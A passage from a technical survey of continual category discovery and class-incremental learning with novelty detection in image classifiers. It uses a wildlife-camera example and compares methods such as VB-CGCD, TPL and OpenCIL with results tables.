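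Here p_old and p_new are the shares of the predicted probability that go to old and new classes, averaged over a batch of pictures. The term is lowest when both are 50%, so it pushes probability towards the new classes. If only 20 of 1,000 pictures from the wildlife camera show raccoon dogs, a 50/50 split is far from the true proportions, and the term could make the model label foxes as raccoon dogs.

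To protect the old classes, Happy computes the mean and covariance of each class's features, samples artificial features from these statistics, and trains on them alongside the new images. It samples more for classes that resemble others, since those are easier to confuse.

### One method step by step

VB-CGCD avoids most of this retraining by keeping the feature extractor fixed. Before any unlabelled pictures arrive, it fine-tunes a pretrained network on the labelled classes and then freezes it. It describes each class by a Gaussian, with a mean and a covariance matrix, and assigns a picture to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. In each session it then does the following:

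1. It computes features for the unlabelled pictures and clusters them, which gives each picture a provisional label.
2. It fits a Gaussian to each provisional new class.
3. It relabels every picture with the class, old or new, whose Gaussian is closest.
4. It refits the new Gaussians to the corrected labels and stops when their spread matches that of the old classes.
5. It stores the new Gaussians, which count as old in the next session.

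The spread matters in step 4 because the Mahalanobis distance to a class shrinks as the class's variance grows. Suppose that, on one feature, raccoon dogs average 4 and foxes average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary between them lies at 7. If the standard deviation for raccoon dogs grows to 2, the boundary moves to 8, and the software now labels foxes between 7 and 8 as raccoon dogs.

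VB-CGCD fits the Gaussians gradually, and their spread increases as it does so. It tracks the ratio

R = log[det(Σ_new) / average of det(Σ_old)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of a class and its determinant, det, measures the overall spread. R is zero when the two spreads match. (The printed rule stops training when R falls below 0.01, which would already be true at the start if the spread grows from a smaller value. The accompanying text calls for stopping when the spreads match.)

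In tests on CIFAR-100, removing this early-stopping rule raised average accuracy on new classes from 79.1% to 81.6%. But accuracy on the originally labelled classes then fell by 15.8 points over the sessions instead of 6.9, and final accuracy over all classes was 77.7% instead of 81.2%. Relabelling contributed only about one point, because the gradual fitting already gives little weight to outliers. Replacing that fitting with a direct calculation of means and covariances lowered final accuracy to 68.9%.

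### Accuracy on old and new classes

The standard test labels half of the classes at the start and introduces the other half over five sessions. Each session also contains some pictures of every earlier class. The table shows accuracy after the last session, as reported in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*. "New" means the classes introduced in that session, and "old" means all others, including those discovered earlier.

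| Dataset | Happy: old | Happy: new | VB-CGCD: old | VB-CGCD: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.0% | 49.5% | 81.8% | 75.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 56.1% | 44.6% | 75.9% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 79.1% | 73.8% | 88.1% | 80.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 56.7% | 33.7% | 67.8% | 54.4% |

VB-CGCD outperforms the other methods on all four datasets, but its own results are weakest on the bird dataset, which has only about 30 pictures per species. It separated pictures of known classes from pictures of new ones with about 65% accuracy on the birds and about 95% on the other three datasets. Covariance is hard to estimate from so few pictures, which is a problem for a camera that photographs a rare new species only ten times.

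New classes also make up a much larger share of the unlabelled pictures in these tests than new animals would in a wildlife camera's pictures. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class. The first session has 400 pictures of each of ten new classes and 100 of each of the fifty old ones, so 44% of its pictures show new classes. The share is still 31% in the last session.

*GOAL* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fixes the classifier's structure in advance. It gives each class a direction in feature space, with equal angles between all the directions (120 degrees for three classes). Labelled classes take some of the directions. In each session, the method clusters the pictures that the model is most certain about and matches the clusters to unused directions. Adding a class therefore doesn't change the directions of the old ones, but the total number of classes has to be chosen beforehand,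 which Han and colleagues name as a limit to address.

The GOAL and virtual-category papers both compare their methods with Happy but not with VB-CGCD. The table shows the final accuracies over all classes side by side.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, as tested against VB-CGCD | 60.8% | 54.9% | 78.6% | 54.4% |
| Virtual categories (2026) | 61.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | not tested |
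| GOAL (2026) | 61.5% | 57.2% | 79.3% | 61.9% |
| VB-CGCD (2025) | 81.2% | 74.5% | 87.3% | 66.4% |

The newer methods are far behind VB-CGCD, and their leads over Happy are mostly small. Happy's reported result also varies between papers (Xiong and colleagues, for example, list it at 75.0% on ImageNet-100), so a lead of one or two points means little.

GOAL's largest claimed advantage over Happy, a reduction in forgetting from 26.4 to 10.3 points averaged over the four datasets, comes from measuring the two methods on different sets of classes. GOAL's own figures are consistent only if "old" means the classes labelled at the start. Happy's figures also include the classes it discovered without labels, which are harder. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* measured Happy's forgetting on the initially labelled classes alone, and the average was 8.6 points, lower than GOAL's.

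VB-CGCD's lead grows when fewer classes are labelled. With 10% of the classes labelled and the rest spread over nine sessions, its final accuracy averaged 67.9% across the four datasets, compared with 38.6% for Happy.

### Should a clustering find "dog" or the breed?

All these scores depend on which grouping counts as correct. To score a clustering, Han and colleagues match clusters to the dataset's classes one to one, choosing the matching that gives the highest accuracy. If a system puts 50 red deer and 50 roe deer into one cluster, all 100 pictures count as correct when the dataset has a single class "deer", but only 50 do when it lists the two species separately.

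Kim and colleagues point out that the choice between "dog" and the breed depends on what the labels are for. Discovery researchers answer that the labelled classes already show what the user wants. In *Exploring the Tradeoff Between Diversity and Discrimination for Continuous Category Discovery*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) cluster the known classes as if they had no labels, then merge clusters whose centres are closer than a threshold. They choose the threshold that brings the number of clusters closest to the true number of known classes and apply it to the new pictures.

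Suppose the camera's known pictures form five clusters: summer foxes, winter foxes, badgers, red deer and roe deer. The two fox clusters are 2 apart, the two deer clusters are 5 apart, and all other pairs are at least 12 apart. The owner labelled three classes (foxes, badgers and deer), so merging clusters less than 6 apart gives the right number of classes. In the new pictures, this threshold merges the summer and winter raccoon dogs, which are 2 apart, and keeps the wild boars, 11 away, separate. But it would also merge raccoons with the raccoon dogs if they were 5 apart. If the owner had labelled the two deer species separately, the right threshold would have been 3, and the raccoons would have had their own class.

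The threshold therefore follows the user's choice of how fine the classes should be, but only as far as the labels reflect it. Kim and colleagues' point still holds, because a person makes that choice when labelling the first classes. A single threshold can't represent labels of mixed fineness, such as one fox species next to a "deer" class that covers several species. The owner may also want finer classes for invasive species than for native ones, and the original labels don't show this.

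Merging does not help when a new class lies inside a known one. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a new type of destroyer, which is a kind of warship and therefore a kind of ship. If "ship" is a known class, a detector can correctly accept the destroyer as a ship and never group it with the novel objects, so someone has to decide to give destroyers their own class.

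NEST instead places each unknown object in a broader category from a tree that people supply. With dogs and giraffes as known classes, it could label a zebra "animal". It learns how much room a category needs for unseen members by hiding known classes during training and assigning them to the category above. Zhang and colleagues found this more accurate than four earlier methods on the same detections. A broad label is useful before anyone has decided how finely to divide the new objects, but it doesn't give the detector a new class to learn.

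### Whole pipelines

OpenHAIV connects detection, clustering and updating in one piece of software, so errors from each step reach the next. Xiang and colleagues trained it on 94 classes of satellite images, then gave it an unlabelled mixture that included 95 new classes. Accuracy on the first 94 classes was 91.3%. The table shows accuracy over all 189 classes after the update, for three novelty scores and three ways to limit forgetting.

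| Novelty score | Staying close to the old model's outputs (LwF) | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay (iCaRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| Highest logit | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| ViM, which combines features and logits | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

If the test images are spread evenly over the classes, a model that learned nothing new and forgot nothing would score about 45%. Only two of the nine combinations beat that, and by at most six points. Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the data for the new classes. The highest logit, the best of the three scores at recognising unseen classes, was right on only 63.9% of images from those classes, so many of these images never reached the clustering step.

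## Why class-incremental learning depends on novelty detection

OpenHAIV detects new classes before it updates its classifier. Kim and colleagues proved that the updated classifier itself needs a form of novelty detection, even if a person has labelled every new picture correctly. They published the core of the proof in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) and extended it to unseen classes in 2023.

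Suppose the camera's software learned fox, badger and deer in task 1, raccoon dog in task 2 and wild boar in task 3, and has a separate classifier head for each task. The raccoon dog head trained on few or no pictures of foxes. When a fox picture arrives without a task number, that head has to treat the fox as unfamiliar, or the software may label it a raccoon dog.

### Splitting the prediction in two

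Kim and colleagues write the probability of a class as a product:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) · P(task k | x)

P(class j | task k, x) is the within-task prediction, which takes the task as given, and P(task k | x) is the task prediction. The equation is the product rule of probability, so it holds for any class-incremental model, even one that doesn't compute the two predictions separately.

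Suppose the software classifies an image of a fox. It gives fox a probability of 0.9 among the classes of task 1, and it gives task 1 a probability of 0.8, so the overall probability of fox is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so the product becomes a sum. The within-task loss of 0.105 and the task loss of 0.223 add up to a total loss of 0.329 (the sum is exact before rounding).

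In task-incremental learning the software receives the task number, so the probability it assigns to the correct task rises from 0.8 to 1, and only the within-task loss of 0.105 remains. In *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a pretrained network with adapters on five image collections. Giving the model the task number after training corrected about 80% of its errors on average.

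### The four theorems

Let H_WP be the within-task loss, H_TP the task loss and H_CIL the loss of the whole class-incremental prediction. Theorem 1 is:

If H_WP ≤ ε and H_TP ≤ δ, then H_CIL ≤ ε + δ.

The proof takes the logarithm of the product, as in the fox example, and shows that H_CIL equals H_WP + H_TP. Reducing either loss therefore reduces H_CIL as long as the other stays the same. If one training run affects both, reducing one may increase the other.

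Theorem 2 connects task prediction to out-of-distribution detection. Each task k has a detector that outputs a probability P′_k that the input belongs to task k. The detectors work separately, so their outputs need not add up to 1. The detector's loss, H_OOD,k, is −log P′_k for an input from task k and −log(1 − P′_k) for an input from any other learned task. Kim and colleagues call this closed-world OOD detection, because the unfamiliar inputs all come from tasks that the model has learned. The theorem has two parts:

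- If H_TP ≤ δ, then every task has a detector with H_OOD,k ≤ δ.
- If H_OOD,k ≤ δ_k for every task, then H_TP ≤ exp(δ_t) · Σ_k [1 − exp(−δ_k)], where t is the input's true task.

We can use the task probabilities as detectors. Suppose the software gives the fox picture 0.80 for task 1, 0.15 for task 2 and 0.05 for task 3. The three detectors then have losses of 0.223, 0.163 and 0.051. None exceeds the task loss of 0.223, because no wrong task can receive more than the 0.20 not assigned to task 1.

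We turn the detectors' outputs into a task prediction by dividing each output by their sum. If the detectors output 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for a fox from task 1, the predicted probability of task 1 is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.288. The theorem guarantees a loss of at most (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/0.9 = 0.444.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the task loss and the sum of the detector losses are equivalent up to a constant factor. But that sum has one term per task, so detectors of the same quality give a worse task prediction as tasks accumulate. If the right task's detector outputs 0.9 and all others output 0.1, the right task gets a probability of 82% with three tasks but only 32% with twenty. The software would still choose the right task, since 0.9 is the largest output, but in practice each added detector might wrongly produce the highest output.

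Theorem 3 combines the first two. If H_WP ≤ ε and H_OOD,k ≤ δ_k for every task, then

H_CIL ≤ ε + exp(δ_t) · Σ_k [1 − exp(−δ_k)]

In the example, the probability of fox is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which gives a loss of 0.393. The guaranteed maximum loss is 0.105 + 0.444, or about 0.55.

Theorem 4 goes in the opposite direction. If H_CIL ≤ η, then there exist a within-task prediction, a task prediction and a detector for each task, each with a loss of at most η. Suppose the software outputs 0.72 for fox, 0.05 for badger, 0.03 for deer, 0.15 for raccoon dog and 0.05 for wild boar. Adding the probabilities within each task gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the detector outputs from the earlier example. Their losses are all below the total loss of 0.329.

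Class-incremental learning depends on novelty detection however the model was trained. If a replay method classifies well, a good novelty detector for each task can be derived from it, even if it never computes a novelty score. So a model from which good detectors can't be derived can't be a good class-incremental classifier.

### An extra task for the unknown

The closed-world formula assigns no probability to an unseen class. If a lynx walks past and all three detectors output 0.1, dividing by their sum gives each task a probability of one third. The division discards how low the outputs were, just as softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

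Kim and colleagues add an imaginary task with a single class, "unknown". Let S be the sum of the detector outputs and U the product of all the values 1 − P′_k. U would be the probability that every detector is right to reject the input, if the detectors were independent. Then

P(task k | x) = P′_k / (S + U)

P(unknown | x) = U / (S + U)

| Animal | Detector outputs | S | U | Task 1 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
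| Fox | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.072 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Lynx | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.729 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The theorems hold in this setting, with slightly different bounds, if each detector also rejects unseen classes. Good within-task prediction and open-world detection are then necessary and sufficient for a good open-world learner.

The formula works less well as tasks accumulate. If twenty detectors all output 0.1 for the lynx, "unknown" gets only 5.7%, barely more than the 4.7% of each learned task. With 22 tasks and the same outputs, every learned task ranks above "unknown", even though each detector gives a 90% probability that the lynx is not from its task. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound approaches zero only if the sum of all the detector losses does. A camera that learns one species at a time would need increasingly accurate detectors.

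### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that no input belongs to two classes or two tasks. A picture of a fox next to a badger violates this assumption, and so does a class that lies inside another, like the destroyers and ships in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues do allow a class to return. If one dataset contains dogs, cats and tigers and a later one contains dogs, computers and cars, they count the later dog pictures as more data for the first task. This requires knowing that the two "dog" labels mean the same thing.

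The proof also concerns a finished model. It gives the losses the model has to reach, but not a way to reach them without old data, and it doesn't address forgetting. Kim and colleagues recommend combining a strong detector with a task-incremental method that already prevents forgetting.

The most important limit is that success at ordinary class-incremental learning implies detection only among the learned tasks. Suppose the software gives the right class at least 99% probability for every fox, badger, deer, raccoon dog and wild boar. It must then be nearly perfect at recognising that a fox doesn't belong to the raccoon dog task. It could still classify a lynx as a fox with 99% probability, because no loss in the closed-world theorems involves a lynx. Kim and colleagues state this limit. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also distinguishes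 inputs unfamiliar to one task, which help to find the right task, from inputs unfamiliar to the whole system.

Their own measurements illustrate the gap. They ran thirteen existing continual-learning methods on the same pretrained network and, after each task, measured how well the model separated the classes learned so far from those of all later tasks. DER++, a replay method, reached a final accuracy of 66.9% and an average AUROC of 78.1%. MUC, a regularisation method, reached only 58.8% accuracy but had a better AUROC, 81.0%. (The definition in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) is narrower, and counts only the next task's classes as unseen.)

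### Better detectors, better accuracy

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues started from two methods that prevent almost all forgetting but need the task number. HAT learns a mask of the units each task uses. While training on a later task, it multiplies the update to each weight by 1 − min(a, b), where a and b stand for the two units the weight connects and equal 1 if an earlier task used that unit and 0 otherwise. A weight between two used units therefore stays fixed. Any other weight can change without affecting the earlier tasks, because their masks switch off the unused unit. SupSup keeps the network's initial weights and selects a different subset of connections for each task.

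To do without the task number, Kim and colleagues run a picture through every task's mask and choose the class with the highest logit across all heads. They then compared two ways of improving detection. ODIN, described earlier, only adjusts a trained network's outputs and inputs. CSI changes the training of each task:

1. It makes two copies of each training picture and flips, recolours or crops them at random.
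2. It adds versions rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats each rotation as a separate class. "Fox" becomes four classes, and a batch of N pictures becomes 8N.
3. It trains the feature extractor to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes far apart.
4. It freezes the feature extractor and trains a classifier on all the upright and rotated classes.
5. For a new picture, it averages the logits from the four rotations.

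The rotated pictures act as artificial unfamiliar inputs, so the network must learn more than the few features that separate a task's classes. Suppose a fox gets logits of 8, 7, 8 and 7 for the four fox classes, an average of 7.5. A raccoon dog might also get 8 when upright but only 3, 4 and 3 when rotated, and its lower average of 4.5 makes it easier to reject. Training takes a lot of computation, with 700 passes over the data for the feature extractor on most of the datasets.

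In the table, AUROC measures how well each task's detector separates its own classes from those of the other learned tasks, and accuracy covers all classes after the last task. DER++ stored 200 old pictures for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the other datasets, while HAT stored none.

| Dataset | HAT + ODIN: AUROC | HAT + ODIN: accuracy | HAT + CSI: AUROC | HAT + CSI: accuracy | DER++: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
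| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 82.5% | 62.6% | 91.2% | 87.8% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 77.8% | 41.2% | 84.5% | 63.3% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 75.4% | 25.8% | 86.5% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 5 tasks | 72.3% | 38.6% | 76.5% | 45.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 71.8% | 30.0% | 78.5% | 47.1% | 30.5% |

SupSup improved similarly, from 46.7% to 65.1% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Kim and colleagues also added CSI's image augmentations to three strong replay methods, and all three got worse. They suggest that the extra training images cause more weight updates and therefore more forgetting, whereas HAT and SupSup prevent forgetting.

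CSI also improves classification within a task, so detection doesn't explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, HAT classifies 84.0% of pictures correctly when it receives the task number, and 92.0% with CSI. Dividing the accuracy without the task number by these figures gives the share of pictures it could classify for which it also finds the right task. CSI raises this share from 49% to 69%. If only this share had changed, accuracy without the task number would have risen from 41% to about 58%, roughly three quarters of the actual gain.

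Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, ran a cleaner test by combining HAT with twenty detection methods. Accuracy was similar across the methods when the model was given the task number, but rose linearly with detection AUROC when it was not. This is the strongest experimental support for the theory, though the test covers only one way of preventing forgetting.

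The link is looser for other kinds of continual learner. Kim and colleagues applied ODIN to thirteen models trained on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. AUROC and accuracy rose or fell together in every model except LwF, whose AUROC fell from 88.3% to 87.1% while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. But in their other four experiments, the two measures moved in opposite directions in 13 of 52 cases.

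One reason is that AUROC only compares scores from the same detector, while task prediction compares scores from different ones. Suppose the raccoon dog head adds 5 to every logit it outputs. Its AUROC stays the same, but the software labels many foxes as raccoon dogs. LwF has a similar bias towards recent tasks, and Kim and colleagues believe that ODIN's temperature partly corrected it. The cross-entropy in the theorems penalises such a bias, so these exceptions don't contradict the theorems. But a better AUROC alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

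A small buffer of old images can correct differences in scale between the heads' outputs. Kim and colleagues used one to rescale and shift each head's outputs, which raised the average accuracy of HAT with CSI over the five experiments from 59.7% to 62.1%.

### MORE, ROW and TPL

CSI works poorly with pretrained networks, so the group's next method, MORE, trains each detector differently. MORE freezes a pretrained transformer and trains small adapters, which HAT protects from later updates. Each task's head has an extra "out-of-distribution" output, which MORE trains on stored images from earlier tasks. A replay method would instead use these images to reduce forgetting of the old classes.

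The head for task 1 has no earlier pictures to learn from when it is first trained. MORE can therefore retrain the older heads after each new task, using the newer classes as further examples of unfamiliar inputs. To classify a picture, MORE ignores the extra output and multiplies each class probability by the inverse of the Mahalanobis distance from the picture to the nearest class in that task.

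MORE's accuracy depends little on buffer size. Halving the buffer lowered MORE's average accuracy from 71.6% to 71.4%, while DER++'s fell from 66.9% to 62.2%. MORE detected the classes of future tasks with an average AUROC of 82.2%, only 1.2 points above MUC. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a similar design, in which every head has an "unknown" output trained on stored images from the other tasks.

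ROW, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, also builds a detector for each task from a pretrained network and stored images. According to Lin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues prove that class-incremental learning is learnable with this approach.

Lin and colleagues then questioned using ordinary OOD detectors to choose the task. An ordinary detector has to reject any kind of unfamiliar input, so it can only measure how typical an input is of the known data. A class-incremental learner chooses only among the few tasks it has learned, and its stored images show what the alternatives look like.

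Suppose that, on one feature, foxes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and raccoon dogs average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A picture at 0 is a more typical fox than a picture at 1, but it is ten times as likely under the raccoon dog distribution as under the fox distribution, because raccoon dogs are concentrated around 0. A picture at 1 is almost certainly a fox. Lin and colleagues prove that the best test of whether an input belongs to a task uses the ratio of its density under that task to its density under the other tasks, p_task(x) / p_other tasks(x). COUQ's ratio of distances makes a similar comparison.

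Their method, TPL, estimates this ratio from the Mahalanobis distance to the task's own classes and the distance to the nearest stored pictures from other tasks, then combines it with the task's highest logit. Using the highest logit alone raised average accuracy from HAT's 63.4% to 68.7%, using the ratio alone raised it to 71.3%, and using both raised it to 76.2%.

The table shows final accuracy. The averages cover the five experiments from the previous table. DER expands the network for each task and is unrelated to DER++. Before pretraining, the researchers removed 389 ImageNet classes that resembled the test classes.

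| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, pretrained | Average, pretrained | Average, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 69.7% | 66.9% | 46.5% |
| DER | 73.3% | 69.8% | 54.2% |
| MORE | 70.2% | 71.6% | 51.2% |
| ROW | 74.7% | 73.7% | 53.1% |
| TPL | 76.5% | 76.2% | 57.5% |
| All data at once (upper target) | 82.8% | 81.3% | not listed |

Without pretraining, DER beats both MORE and ROW. Lin and colleagues left HAT and SupSup with CSI out of their comparison because these work poorly with pretrained networks. But Kim and colleagues found that SupSup with CSI averaged 61.2% without pretraining, higher than TPL. Several baselines, including DER++, have the same averages in both papers, so the figures are probably comparable.

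### Where the approach stands in 2026

The accuracies from 2022 and 2023 are now out of date, largely because of stronger pretrained networks. TPL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks rises from 76.5% to 82.4% when its network is pretrained on all of ImageNet, including the classes that resemble the test classes.

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-driven OOD Detectors Are Class-Incremental Learners*, still build one detector per task. Like GOAL, their method, GOD, fixes equally spaced directions for the classes, but it does so separately for each task. It trains the features of each class to cluster tightly around that class's direction. The score for a class is the cosine of the angle between the picture's features and the class's direction. GOD stores no old pictures.

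On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, GOD reached a final accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 87.3% for the best earlier method tested. That lead is small, and Jia and colleagues used only one random seed. On pictures of car models, which differ more subtly, GOD reached 66.8% and the next best method reached 61.8%. Jia and colleagues describe GOD's heads as rejecting unfamiliar inputs, but GOD still labels each picture with the closest class across all heads, so a picture of a lynx would get one of the learned labels even if GOD had never learned that class.

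Xu and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and correct its choice of task afterwards. Their correction, FDC, has three parts:

- It reduces the influence of features that the task's own pictures rarely use.
- It checks whether the remaining deviation from the task's typical features looks more like that of the task's own pictures or that of other tasks' pictures, which is a likelihood ratio like TPL's.
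- It measures how similar the picture is to the task's nearest class average.

They first tested the simpler explanation, that heads trained separately produce logits on different scales. Standardising each head's highest logit changed accuracy by less than one point on every dataset. FDC raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across eight existing methods and five datasets. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, the best combination reached 89.8%. Accuracy is still much higher when the model is given the task number, so task prediction remains a main weakness of these models.

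The tests of FDC measure accuracy only on learned classes. *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse* (2026), co-written by two contributors to the original theory, also covers unseen classes. Its method, AnaNC, keeps a pretrained network frozen and calculates, without training, a feature space in which each class gathers around its mean. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in both continual learning and detecting unseen inputs. Because the network never changes, learning a new class can't damage the features that the detector uses for the old ones.

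## What continual learning does to a novelty detector

AnaNC protects its detector by never changing the network. Most continual learners change theirs, but nearly all the novelty scores described so far were designed for a network that has finished training.

Suppose the camera's software knows foxes, badgers and deer and now trains on raccoon dogs, while wild boars are still unseen. The update can upset the detector in three ways, even if no animal looks any different from before:

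- Stored class statistics go out of date. The software stored an average fox at (5, 5) in feature space and rejects anything more than 2 away from every class average. The update changes the feature extractor, and the same fox pictures now lie around (8, 5), so the detector rejects most foxes. Recomputing the average would fix this, but the software no longer has the old fox pictures.
- Confidence in old classes falls. A badger picture used to get logits of 4 for badger, 1 for fox and 0 for deer, which gives badger a probability of 93.6%. The update lowers the badger logit to 2.5 and adds a raccoon dog logit of 1.5, so the probability of badger is now 59.8%. The software still gives the right answer, but a threshold of 80% rejects the picture.
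- Unseen classes move towards the newest class. A boar used to get logits of 1, 1.5 and 0.5 for fox, badger and deer. Its highest probability was 50.6%, so the software rejected it. The new raccoon dog output, fresh from training, gives the boar a logit of 4. The software now accepts the boar as a raccoon dog with a probability of 86.1%.

A different threshold would not help, because the boar now scores as more familiar than the badger.

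### Known, unseen and forgotten pictures

Aljundi and colleagues were the first to study novelty detectors on a continual learner. They sorted the test pictures into three sets instead of the usual two:

- "In" holds pictures of learned classes that the model currently classifies correctly.
- "Out" holds pictures of classes that the model has not learned yet.
- "Forgotten" holds pictures that the model classified correctly just after learning their class but now gets wrong.

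Whether the detector should flag a forgotten badger depends on what happens to flagged pictures. If a person labels them, flagging the badger is useful because the label can help restore the lost class. If the software automatically turns flagged pictures into new classes, it may end up with two badger classes. Aljundi and colleagues hoped that forgotten pictures would score lower than known ones but higher than unseen ones, so that a system could treat them separately.

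The experiments used two task sequences. One divides the 200 classes of TinyImageNet into ten random groups of twenty, so old and new pictures differ only in class. The other consists of eight datasets: flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers.

Some learners had a separate head for each task and received the task number. They were trained with plain sequential training, LwF or MAS, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Others had one shared head and replayed 25 or 50 stored pictures per class. The shared-head setting is more realistic and much harder. On TinyImageNet, final average accuracy was 69.4% for LwF with task numbers and 26.2% for plain replay with 25 pictures per class.

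The four detectors were the highest softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder (a generative model of the known data). The simplest one, softmax, did best overall. The others had weaknesses that a fixed model would not have exposed:

- The Mahalanobis detector kept its old class averages while the network changed. With SSIL, a replay method that concentrates on preserving softmax outputs, it was close to chance.
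- The autoencoder also had to learn the tasks one after another, and it forgot them. Its AUROC was reasonable on the first task and then dropped rapidly.
- On the eight datasets, ODIN was the best detector when the known pictures came only from the newest task or only from earlier ones. But it fell behind softmax and Mahalanobis when all the known pictures were pooled, which suggests that its scores depend heavily on the head that produced them.

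The softmax score got worse at detecting novelty as tasks accumulated, even though it uses no stored statistics that could go out of date. Any method that protects the classifier's outputs also protects this score. The table shows its AUROC late in the TinyImageNet sequence.

| Learner | Newest classes against unseen ones | Earlier classes against unseen ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 80% | 64% |
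| MAS | 74% | 75% |
| LwF | 77% | 77% |

MAS and LwF protect the detection of old classes but somewhat weaken the detection of new ones, because limiting changes to the network makes it learn the new classes less well.

Forgetting in the usual sense can't explain these declines, because the In set contains only pictures the model still classifies correctly. A likelier cause is the size of the features. After the first task, known pictures had clearly larger features than unseen ones, the same difference that Vaze and colleagues found in fixed classifiers. In later stages the difference disappeared.

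### Forgotten pictures look unseen

Aljundi and colleagues use the detection error to measure how well a detector tells forgotten pictures apart from the other two sets. The detection error is the lowest average of the two error rates that any threshold achieves, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the errors just before the last task.

| Sequence and learner | Forgotten against unseen: softmax | Forgotten against unseen: ODIN | Forgotten against still correct: softmax |
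|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets, plain training | 35.3% | 4.2% | 33.5% |
| Eight datasets, MAS | 14.6% | 2.1% | 21.3% |
| TinyImageNet, plain training | 49.4% | 49.3% | 35.6% |
| TinyImageNet, MAS | 48.6% | 47.0% | 18.9% |
| TinyImageNet, replay with 25 per class | 46.5% | 45.5% | 30.6% |
| TinyImageNet, SSIL with 25 per class | 42.1% | 39.1% | 32.9% |

When the unseen pictures come from a different dataset, ODIN separates them from forgotten ones almost perfectly. On TinyImageNet, neither score does much better than guessing. The wildlife camera is more like TinyImageNet, since it photographs badgers and boars in the same forest through the same lens. Its software might flag a forgotten badger but could not tell it from a new species, so the flagged pictures would include both.

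Aljundi and colleagues also tried to avoid outdated class statistics. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, which can stand in for the class average because training keeps them up to date. Their score is the cosine similarity between a picture's features and each class's weights, averaged over the classes using the softmax probabilities. If a picture gets probabilities of 0.9 for fox and 0.1 for badger, and its similarities to the two are 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.

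The gains were small. For plain sequential training on TinyImageNet, mean AUROC rose from 71.0% with softmax to 72.5% with the new score and 72.8% with a variant that also compares the picture with the runner-up classes. With SSIL, softmax was ahead of both new scores by one to two points, although Aljundi and colleagues describe the new scores as better in the different settings.

### OpenCIL: four learners and fifteen detectors

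In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison without task numbers, combining four class-incremental learners (iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER) with fifteen detectors. The learners trained on CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time with 2,000 stored images, or on ImageNet a hundred classes at a time with 20,000.

Nine of the detectors are post-hoc scores. The other six normally retrain the network, which would cause more forgetting. Miao and colleagues therefore froze the network after each step and trained an extra classifier head that only the detector uses, so no detector could change a learner's accuracy.

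Each benchmark drew its unknown pictures from six outside datasets. For CIFAR-100, two were near (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet) and four were far (handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes). The known pictures came from all learned classes, whether or not the model still classified them correctly, so flagging a forgotten picture as unknown counts as an error.

Miao and colleagues found two biases, which correspond to the badger and the boar above. Learners were less confident about pictures of old classes than about pictures from outside datasets. When they accepted an outside picture, they were much more confident when assigning it to a new class than to an old one. Both biases grew with each step. Imbalanced training data helps explain this. In the last step on CIFAR-100, each new class has 500 pictures, while the ninety old classes share 2,000, or about 22 each.

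The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over all steps and the six outside datasets. "Best of 15" is whichever of the fifteen detectors did best with that learner. BER is the remedy Miao and colleagues propose.

| Learner | CIFAR-100: softmax | CIFAR-100: ODIN | CIFAR-100: best of 15 | CIFAR-100: BER | ImageNet: softmax | ImageNet: ODIN | ImageNet: best of 15 | ImageNet: BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
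| iCaRL | 67.8 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| BiC | 66.7 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.9 |
| WA | 70.5 | 71.9 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| FOSTER | 71.7 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 70.5 |

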